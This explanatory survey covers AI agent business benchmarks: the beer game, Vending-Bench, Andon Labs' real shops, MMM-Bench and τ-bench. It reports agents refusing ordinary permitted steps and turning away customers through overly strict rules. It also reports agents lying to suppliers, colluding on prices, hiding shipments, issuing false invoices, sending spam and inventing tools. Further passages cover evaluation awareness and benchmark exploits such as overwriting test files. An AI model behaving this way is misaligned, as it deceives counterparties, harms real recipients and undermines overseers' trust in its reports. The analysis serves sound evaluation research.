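The effects of prompts and shared information were less consistent. The reworded goal cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44 per cent. In Long and colleagues' table, it raised costs by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 70 per cent for Qwen, although they describe its effect on more advanced models as negligible. Telling agents about current demand helped every model. Five weeks of past demand, with an analysis of its ups and downs, helped GPT-4o mini even more but worked less well than current demand alone for the more advanced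 models. Information about stock and beer on the way, which Sterman's players had used poorly, helped little and often made the swings worse.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, got a different result from Long and colleagues when they shared information about stock and backlogs. They tested teams of DeepSeek and GPT models, with 32 runs of 20 weeks for each set-up. Sharing made orders steadier for all four models tested in teams that used a single model. But they measured how much orders varied, while Long and colleagues measured costs, and they used different models and a different pattern of demand. It is not clear which of these differences matters.

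Customer demand was random, between zero and eight cases a week, and players knew this range in advance. The bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more at each step up the chain, is avoidable here, because a player who keeps a fixed stock target and counts everything on order toward it only has to reorder what they sold. The agents' orders still showed the effect, as people's do.

The agents were less like people in how widely their results varied. Without shared information, the median variance of orders was 18.7 for teams of DeepSeek-V3, and 20.5 and 30.9 for human teams at two American universities. The mean variances were 39 for the DeepSeek teams but 8,434 and 1,148 for the human teams, because a few human games went out of control. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found a similar mismatch across nine experiments on business decisions, including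 a version of the beer game. Language models often showed the same effects as people, such as ordering more under one payment scheme than another, but the spread of their answers frequently differed from that of people's answers. The study left out models trained to reason at length, so newer systems may behave differently.

### Had the models seen the game before?

MIT Sloan describes the beer game as one of the oldest and most widely used management simulations, and the training data of any large language model almost certainly includes descriptions of it. Long and colleagues' prompt names the game in its first line, and their test uses the standard demand pattern. A model could therefore draw on those descriptions to predict that demand will rise once, from four to eight, and to count beer that has been ordered but not yet delivered. Long and colleagues do not report testing whether this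 happened.

Recall from training is unlikely to explain most of the success. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, was presumably also trained on text about the game, yet it spent $11,743, more than three times the student average. The much smaller Qwen, which has less room to store such details, did best. If the agents had been recalling and following the standard advice, they should also have behaved more consistently from run to run and had no trouble when customers bought four cases every week.

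Remembering the game may still have given some models an advantage over students who were new to it. Researchers could easily check this with the method of Mystery Blocksworld, by changing the beer to hospital bandages, altering the delays and making demand fall where it normally rises. If the models' costs rose much more than those of people facing the same changes, the original scores would partly reflect familiarity with the game.

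### Giving a machine a test made for people

The OECD began a project called AI and the Future of Skills to find out which human skills AI can reproduce, and considered using existing tests for this. In the project's first volume, published in 2021, Greiff and Dörendahl discuss educational tests, including the PISA item with the air conditioner. They make five recommendations:

1. Choose skills whose importance is well established in research and widely accepted in schools and at work.
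2. Use enough good items for each skill, in different contexts, because a result on one item says little about the ability behind it.
3. Use only tests with a measurement theory that links answers to the ability, such as the Rasch model in PISA.
4. Prefer tests that record how the test-taker reached an answer, so that researchers can see where an AI system goes wrong.
5. Use only tasks that the AI can understand and, in principle, perform. A task that requires physical action, for example, is meaningless for a program without a body.

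The beer game does well on the fourth and fifth criteria. Language models can read the weekly figures and reply with a number, and every order is on record, so researchers could estimate α and β for an agent as Sterman did for people. It does badly on the second and third criteria, where MicroDYN does well, because one game is a single long item, like one run of the Tailorshop, and its cost score has no measurement theory behind it.

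For its 2023 volume, the OECD next asked experts to judge whether AI could carry out practical tasks from occupational certification exams. These tasks are closer to real work than school tests are, but the experts found them difficult to judge. A single task may require language, vision and physical movement, and a short description leaves unclear how much an engineer may adapt the system or the workplace beforehand.

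In 2025 the organisation published its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI in nine areas, such as language, problem solving and manipulation of objects, rather than scoring it on any one human test. Each area has a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning full human ability. Experts used benchmarks and their own judgement to rate the AI systems of late 2024, and put them at level 2 or 3 in every area. Those ratings are now out of date, but the scales can still show in which areas AI has improved. The scales depend on experts agreeing about what each level means, a weakness that a test with fixed scoring avoids.

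### Why equal scores can mean different things

A test samples a few tasks, and its users draw conclusions about many others. They can check these conclusions for people, because researchers have tested thousands of people and know which abilities tend to go together. For example, a student who solves hard equations can almost always do simple arithmetic, so nobody needs to test both. An AI system may not have the same combination of strengths, and a correlation found among people is no evidence that it does.

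In the Rasch model, when everyone takes the same items, a test-taker's estimated ability depends only on how many they solve, not on which ones. Suppose that on a ten-item test, a student solves the five items that most people find easy and a program solves the five that most people find hard. Both get the same ability estimate, but it is a reasonable summary only of the student. From that estimate, we would predict that the program can probably solve another easy item, which may well be wrong. For this reason, PISA's analysts look for items that are unexpectedly hard in one country, and a comparison of people with machines needs the same check.

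In the beer game, opposite mistakes can lead to the same cost. Holding 40 unneeded cases for a week costs $20, and so does owing customers 20 cases. An overcautious team can therefore have the same total as one that constantly runs out, though a brewery would need to fix different things in each. Teams with the same average cost can also carry very different risks. The human and DeepSeek teams, for example, had similar typical games, but only the human games occasionally went out of control.

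People and language models also played under different conditions. Sterman's players worked under time pressure and did their bookkeeping by hand, while a program gave the models correct figures every week. People may therefore lose money through slips that have little to do with judgement. Models can fail for reasons that would hardly affect a person. Long and colleagues found that Phi-4 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Giving people the same automatic records would make the comparison fairer, but the game would be less like the one used in decades of human studies.

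Comparing costs is still useful. A brewery that wants to know which team would run this particular chain more cheaply doesn't need to know whether the players think alike. A low cost in the game is harder to use as evidence that a model can manage a warehouse or negotiate with a supplier. The same inference about a person relies on what is known about other people, but researchers have to test it directly for an AI agent. They have begun to do so with business simulations made for AI, which include a wider range of tasks.

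## Vending-Bench, a simulated shop and the real shops that followed

Vending-Bench is a simulated vending-machine business that an AI agent runs on its own for months. It resembles the Tailorshop, but the agent also has to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email. Backlund and Petersson (2025) introduced it in *Vending-Bench* to test whether a model that can handle each small task can keep doing so sensibly over a long period. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents and has since put several in charge of real shops.

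The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them, and orders goods, which reach a storeroom a few days later. A second program stands in for a human helper and stocks the machine, sets prices and collects cash on the agent's instructions. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it receives a sales report and any new email.

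The wholesalers are real companies, but in the first version GPT-4o writes their replies, using information about each company from the web. The agent can therefore ask a supplier anything, but two agents that make the same request may get different answers. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test with a simulated online shop, is better standardised in this respect because a fixed program decides every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decision into words.

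Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula. For each product, GPT-4o supplies normal daily sales, a reference price, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine, and adds random noise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a can of soda costs the agent $1 and sells 10 a day at its reference price of $2, and that each 1 per cent increase in price cuts sales by 1.5 per cent. At $2, the agent earns $10 a day from soda. At $2.40, it sells 7 cans and earns $9.80. If it keeps the price at $2 but negotiates the wholesale price down to 50 cents, it earns $15. In this example, bargaining matters much more than fine-tuning the price.

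### The first results

In the first version, a run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, counting cash and unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average over five runs, $2,218, but finished its worst run with $476. Four of the nine models ended with less than $500 on average.

One person also played for five hours, finishing with $844 after 67 simulated days. A single human run is a weak basis for comparing models with people, and the runs also differed in length, with one o3-mini run covering 222 days.

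Many of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived, and didn't check again that afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and closed it, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and demanded $30,926.50 with one second's notice. An o3-mini agent began typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

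Running out of memory does not seem to explain these failures. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, or pieces of words, though they could also keep notes. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after this memory filled up, and in a separate test GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. The common trigger suggests that the results depended heavily on the hour at which deliveries arrived in the simulation. With morning deliveries, the same models might have looked much steadier.

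### Version 2 and the Arena

Andon Labs released a second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025, after several months of running real vending machines. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or try to change the terms after a deal. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and every run lasts a year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The score is only the final bank balance, so unsold stock doesn't count.

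An agent that does nothing runs out of money after 250 days. In the first version, an agent that stopped working partway through a short run could still keep most of its starting money.

In the Arena version, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can undercut one another, trade goods or make agreements by email, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately. A price that works well for an agent on its own may fail if a rival sells the same drink for less.

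The table shows part of the leaderboard from September 2026.

| Model | Average final balance | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ± $373 |

The best agents now complete the year and earn many times their starting balance. The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is much smaller than the spread in either model's results, so their ranking is weak evidence that one is better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models on 24 September. Over six runs each, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. A simulated year cost $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

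Newer models do not always score higher. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422. In a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described a similar drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and said that Anthropic had removed a part of Opus 4.8's training meant to develop business skills. If that caused the drop, the benchmark measures business training as well as the general ability to stay on course for a year, and a low score doesn't show which is lacking.

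### How well would a person do?

People often compare these scores with a human figure of $63,000, which no player actually earned. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, describes it as Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could achieve. The estimate assumes that a good player studies the first 60 days of sales, finds the best mix of products, gets suppliers to halve their prices, and then earns about $206 a day for the other 302 days. These assumptions may be reasonable, but a real player's score would be much better evidence.

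*AutoVend* (2026) lists five other benchmarks in which agents run shops, and one of these does have human players. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of running an online shop, using 98,843 product records from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. The player starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000, and can list up to 50 products. When a customer orders something, the player buys it from a supplier immediately but gets the customer's money later. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive later, so the player has to work out which earlier decision caused them.

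Three people with no e-commerce experience finished with about 217,600 yuan on average. The best of 16 AI set-ups, Qwen3.7-Max with extra tools for memory and planning, averaged about 59,500, or 27 per cent as much. A simple program that checked the shop daily and filled empty product slots from a market report made about 24,500, and six of the AI set-ups did worse.

The people had a lower profit margin than the best AI set-up, at 35 per cent compared with 47 per cent, but they handled 9,442 orders to its 1,929. They kept working all year, and changed their products with the seasons and as they had more cash. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent went from 47 products to three by removing slow-selling ones, on the mistaken assumption that this would send more customers to the others. A Kimi K2.6 agent concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and took no action in most of the remaining decision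 periods.

MerchantBench's three human players are too few for a precise average, and its AI models predate GPT-6. GPT-5.6 Sol made about a quarter of the human average in its better set-up. GPT-6 Astra earned 61 per cent more than GPT-5.6 Sol in Vending-Bench 2, and a similar improvement in MerchantBench would still leave it well below the human players. MerchantBench's comparison between people and models is much more informative than the $63,000 estimate because both faced the same simulated market.

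### Lies and price agreements

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 learn from the system prompt that only their bank balance at the end of the year counts. The prompt contains no instruction to deceive anyone, but many agents do. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid one distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it used to pay these lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest score, so an agent can do well without deception.

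In the Arena, Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Some agreements did not last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

According to Petersson, a Claude Fable agent considered refusing a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. This is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which makes the agents' behavior harder to interpret.

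The runs can be read as a warning about how agents will behave in business. The agents had ordinary tools and an ordinary aim. A company that tells an agent to maximise profit creates much the same incentive, and may not read every email the agent sends. On this reading, the lies matter even though the suppliers are simulated, because the agents found lying useful without being told to do it.

The other reading is that the agents were playing a game. People bluff at poker and break alliances in board games without being dishonest at work. A prompt that makes money the only measure of success resembles the rules of a game. The suppliers also reward some bluffs that an experienced wholesaler might reject. An agent that thinks no real person is involved may have no reason to be fair.

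Astra behaved differently under the same rules, which suggests that the prompt alone does not cause the lying. If an agent lied because it thought it was playing a game, that is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent could also mistake a real customer for a simulated one.

Some agents have also behaved badly outside simulations. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. A Qwen 3.8 agent sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and a Grok 4.5 agent collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. These agents might also have suspected they were being tested, but the people who received the messages were real. The best evidence would come from giving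 the same agent identical choices, once when it thinks it is in a simulation and once when it does not.

### Project Vend and the office vending machines

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Employees could message the agent on Slack. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shop.

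The shop lost money, mostly because the agent was too accommodating. It gave employees discount codes, handed out some goods for free, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. For about a day, it claimed to be a person and promised to make deliveries wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic thought that training the model to be a helpful assistant had probably made it too willing to agree to requests, and that better instructions and tools would fix many of the problems.

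By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 during a "happy hour" and sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another made up a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and kept defending the claim when staff questioned it.

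Many of the customers worked in AI and enjoyed trying to trick the agents, often several times a day at each site. Ordinary office workers would probably have asked for fewer absurd discounts. Petersson says that the machines began to work reasonably well about six months after the first ones started, and that Andon Labs eventually found them too easy and moved on to larger businesses.

### The Stockholm café and the San Francisco shop

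In 2026 Andon Labs rented a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona hired two baristas, negotiated with suppliers and managed the staff over Slack. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in the first two weeks.

Mona also missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries. It placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. Later, it gave a 99 per cent discount to a customer who asked for one.

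Petersson said, without naming the currency, that the café had lost about 6,000 over a few months under Gemini. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which was harder to manipulate and seemed to do better. But when staff asked GPT-5.5 about the opening hours, it concluded that they were ideal because the café had made no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

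Claude runs a shop on Union Street in San Francisco and has hired staff there. Andon Labs let the agent decide for itself what to do with the space. Petersson said this business was doing poorly as well.

### MMM-Bench

In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), agents must find a business idea as well as run the business. Three models each started five real companies on 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. Agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something customers could not get from a chatbot.

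| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

After 77 hours, all fifteen companies had lost money, a total of $2,742 before the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 found some demand but spent too much on advertising. It sold two orders of same-day funeral programmes for $338, but the company that sold them still lost $503. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4 per cent or so for businesses run by people.

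All fifteen companies lost money, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model is best at business. The 77-hour test was also too short to tell whether Fable's companies could have become profitable, since many human founders would lose money in their first three days too. The agents could set up a working business and sometimes find customers, but they could not make a quick profit.

### What the simulation showed and what it missed

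Several failures in the real businesses had appeared in Vending-Bench first. Its agents misread deliveries and invented explanations for the problems, much as the office shopkeeper later invented a payment account and a conversation with a nonexistent restocking worker. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent kept ordering goods when it already had stock in the storeroom, which resembled Mona's repeated orders. Agents in the first simulation also did less over time, and Bottleneck Labs found that almost all of its agents chose to sleep for most of their 72 hours.

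Giving in to customers was the most expensive weakness in the early real shops. The first Vending-Bench could not have revealed it, because it simulated customers with a formula that reduced drink sales when prices rose but didn't include requests for discounts, claims of customer loyalty or suggestions for a happy hour. Version 2 added refund demands and dishonest suppliers, which partly test the same weakness.

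The simulation also omits the problem of finding customers, since people walk past a vending machine whether or not it advertises. That was a central difficulty in MMM-Bench, where all 12 sales came through Google Ads. The simulated machine has no employees or kitchen either, so the simulation would not reveal that an agent might write to regulators in a barista's name or buy eggs it can't cook.

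None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. Anthropic's shop used a later Claude model than the first simulation did, with different tools and with human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss in MMM-Bench does not contradict GPT-6 Astra's success in Vending-Bench 2, because the model version, the type of business and the time allowed all differed. Even the change of model at the Stockholm café is hard to judge, because Gemini managed the café while newspapers covered its opening and GPT-5.5 took over afterwards.

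A fairer test would fit the simulation to sales records from real vending machines, then have the same models run both the simulated machines and several similar ones in real offices. If the models that earned most in the simulation also earned most in the offices, the simulation's scores would have some predictive validity, which one café and one shop are too few to establish.

Andon Labs has started copying its real businesses into simulations. Each copy includes the agent's messages and records up to a chosen moment, and everything after that is simulated. Petersson says this makes agents much less likely to notice that they are in a simulation, especially in the first few exchanges.

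After a radio station run by Gemini played a song closely associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request, the company used the method to repeat the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90 per cent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. The same method could measure how often an agent would grant a 99 per cent discount, but not whether the customer would have returned to pay full price.

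## τ-bench, customer service with simulated customers

In τ-bench, the agent spends the whole test dealing with customer requests such as discounts and refunds, which customers could not ask for in the first version of Vending-Bench. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. Tau is short for "tool-agent-user".

In the test, the agent works with a database of customers, products and orders, or of flights and bookings. It can search or change the database using a set of small programs called tools, and a written policy states what it may do. A simulated user plays the customer by following a private instruction of a few sentences. The original version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

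The agent doesn't see the instruction given to the simulated customer, so it has to ask what the customer wants. The customer may request something the company doesn't allow, because it has no access to the database or the policy.

### One retail task, from request to score

Consider an invented example with rules typical of the retail tasks. A customer has received order 4417, which contains a desk lamp and a kettle. The simulated customer is told to exchange the lamp for a brighter one and the kettle for a black one, to accept a steel kettle if black is out of stock, and to ask what the exchange will cost.

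Under the policy, the agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode. It can exchange only items from delivered orders. It must list the changes and get a clear yes before it makes them, and it can use the exchange tool only once per order.

The agent asks for the customer's name and postcode, finds the account and opens the order. The customer mentions the lamp. A careful agent asks whether the customer wants to exchange anything else, learns about the kettle, finds that black is out of stock and offers steel. It then quotes a total of $12, gets the customer's agreement and makes both exchanges together. A hasty agent exchanges the lamp as soon as the customer agrees to it, and then cannot exchange the kettle.

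| Order 4417 | At the start | After the careful agent | After the hasty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Delivered | Exchange requested | Exchange requested |
| Old items | None | Lamp, kettle | Lamp |
| New items | None | Bright lamp, steel kettle | Bright lamp |
| Amount due | $0 | $12 | $8 |

To score the task, a program carries out the task author's reference actions on a fresh copy of the database and checks that the result exactly matches the database the agent left behind. The program also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed, in this case the number 12. An agent that passes both checks gets 1 and any other agent gets 0, so the hasty agent gets the same score as one that never answered.

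This scoring takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same conversation. It is also crude, since a message quoting a price of $120 would pass the second check because "120" contains "12".

### Succeeding every time

τ-bench's other contribution is a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the following for each task and average the results:

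C(c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of these contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 for that task is therefore 15/70, or about 21 per cent. Raising the success rate of 75 per cent to the fourth power would give 32 per cent. This method overestimates pass^4 on average because it can count the same success more than once.

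The table compares two agents that each succeed in 75 per cent of all attempts. Agent A succeeds in six of eight attempts at every task. Agent B always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 75% | 75% |
| pass^2 | 54% | 75% |
| pass^4 | 21% | 75% |
| pass^8 | 0% | 75% |

An airline would much rather have Agent B. Hundreds of customers a day may ask for the same kind of change, and the airline can send its staff the requests that Agent B can't handle. Agent A makes mistakes with every kind of request, so staff would have to check everything it does.

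A high pass^8 shows reliability only in a narrow range of situations. Attempts at the same task differ because the agent's and the simulated user's words are sampled partly at random, but the same model plays the customer with the same instruction every time. An agent could have a high pass^8 and still do badly with customers who write differently.

### Newer versions and scores

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks overall, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25 per cent. Sierra has since released two larger versions of τ-bench.

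*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. A customer with no signal may have to change a setting on the phone, and the agent can only explain how. Agents did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves.

Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026. Its new banking tasks come with 698 company documents, and the agent must work out which ones apply. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at the time, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25 per cent of these tasks. Models reached only 40 per cent even when they received exactly the documents they needed, so finding the right documents was only part of the problem.

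τ³-bench also includes spoken versions of the older tasks. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice agent improved from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 67 per cent in April 2026, compared with about 85 per cent for text models that reason before answering.

Newer models now score so similarly on the airline tasks of τ²-bench that the tasks no longer separate them. The *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* of a service that routes requests to different AI models lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.2 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2, Claude Opus 5 at 78.8 and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7. A small model called Ling 3.1 Flash scored 79.3 per cent at about 3 cents a task, while Fable 5 cost 92 cents. Faulty tasks or confused simulated customers may cause many of the remaining failures, but somebody would have to read the failed conversations to find out.

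### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent could pass 38 per cent of the original airline tasks without doing anything. In these tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty message also passes. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent on the full set of airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. In retail, the agent that did nothing passed 6 per cent of the tasks.

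A test like this should include impossible requests, because a shop assistant who agrees to everything costs the shop money. The flaw is that a polite refusal and silence get the same score. Repeated attempts can't reveal the problem either, because an agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its pass^8 is also 38 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues also found a few tasks in which the required information was text copied straight from the database. An agent that sent the customer the entire database would pass these, because its message would contain the required text.

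They audited ten popular agent benchmarks, mainly to check whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested and whether a passing score means that it solved the task. Seven benchmarks had flaws on the first point, and seven had flaws on the second. All ten left out information that readers need to interpret the results.

Some of the other faults were worse than τ-bench's. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the files used to check its work and score 100 per cent without solving anything. Faults can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites, and later changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

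The team then used its checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills. One type of attack sends a database a SLEEP command to make it pause. The benchmark counted this attack as successful whenever the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, whether or not the command ran. Fixing this and another fault removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

### Wrong answer keys

If a task's reference answer is wrong, agents that solve the task correctly are penalised. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, on Princeton University's independent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their scoring or instructions. The university's cleaned set, described in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26. Some of the discarded answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy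 does not allow it to cancel, and some tasks were impossible because they referred to dates in the past.

Sierra has since corrected many of the tasks. Its *τ-Bench* repository lists more than 75 fixes in τ³-bench, based largely on an outside analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. The fixes removed wrong expected actions, clarified vague instructions and specified what simulated customers should do if their first choice was unavailable. Scores from before and after the fixes are not comparable.

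Other benchmarks have needed similar repairs. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of command-line work, corrected 28 tasks. The instructions for one had specified a database query in one language, but the check was for another. After the corrections, no task remained that every agent failed.

The software around the model also affects the score. On Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, the same o4-mini model scored 56 per cent in one set-up and 18 per cent in another. The university withdrew the results of a third set-up in December 2025, after finding that the set-up's worked examples included tasks from the test.

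### Real people in place of the simulated customer

Besides correct tasks, τ-bench needs simulated customers that behave like real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant played the customer in four retail tasks, chatting with the same GPT-4o agent as the simulated customers. The study used τ-bench's own scoring.

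The researchers first ran all 115 retail tasks with four different models as the customer. The same agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o, 71.3 per cent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of 9 points is enough to change an agent's place on a leaderboard, so companies that use different simulated customers can't safely compare their scores.

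For the part with people, the team chose 18 tasks based on how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts at each with a GPT-4o customer. They included three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five, so the agent's success rate with the simulated customer was 50 per cent across the set by design.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, which was close to its rate with the simulated customer only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With people, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time. The average absolute gap across the six levels of difficulty was 15.1 percentage points.

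Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the team selected them. An agent that succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they seemed. If so, new runs with the same simulated customer would also have produced some successes. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60 to 39 per cent, since the agent's average across all retail tasks was above 60. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one odd task could have a large effect.

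### Differences between groups of speakers

The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people. In the other countries, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34. The table compares the five groups of that age.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulated customer, in points |
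|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Differences in the agent's success between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialect groups was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of AAVE. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated customer was also a poorer stand-in for AAVE speakers, with an average gap of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

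Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. Only 22 AAVE speakers were in this age group, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong in 39.0 per cent of tasks with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2 per cent. It may have misunderstood AAVE speakers more often. Participants may also have left out or changed details from their instructions. The success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

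The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer alone for 62 per cent of the failures, compared with 40 per cent when the customer was simulated. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. The human results are harder to interpret because the participants were acting too. A paid participant reading from a script might forget about exchanging a kettle, which someone who really wanted the exchange would be unlikely to do. The agent might therefore do better with real customers than it did in the study.

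### A larger comparison

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer, with three conversations for each of the 165 original tasks. They compared these people with 31 simulated users, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8 per cent with one of them.

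The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more information at once. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. In the example with the lamp and the kettle, such a customer would probably mention both items in the first message, so the hasty agent would pass.

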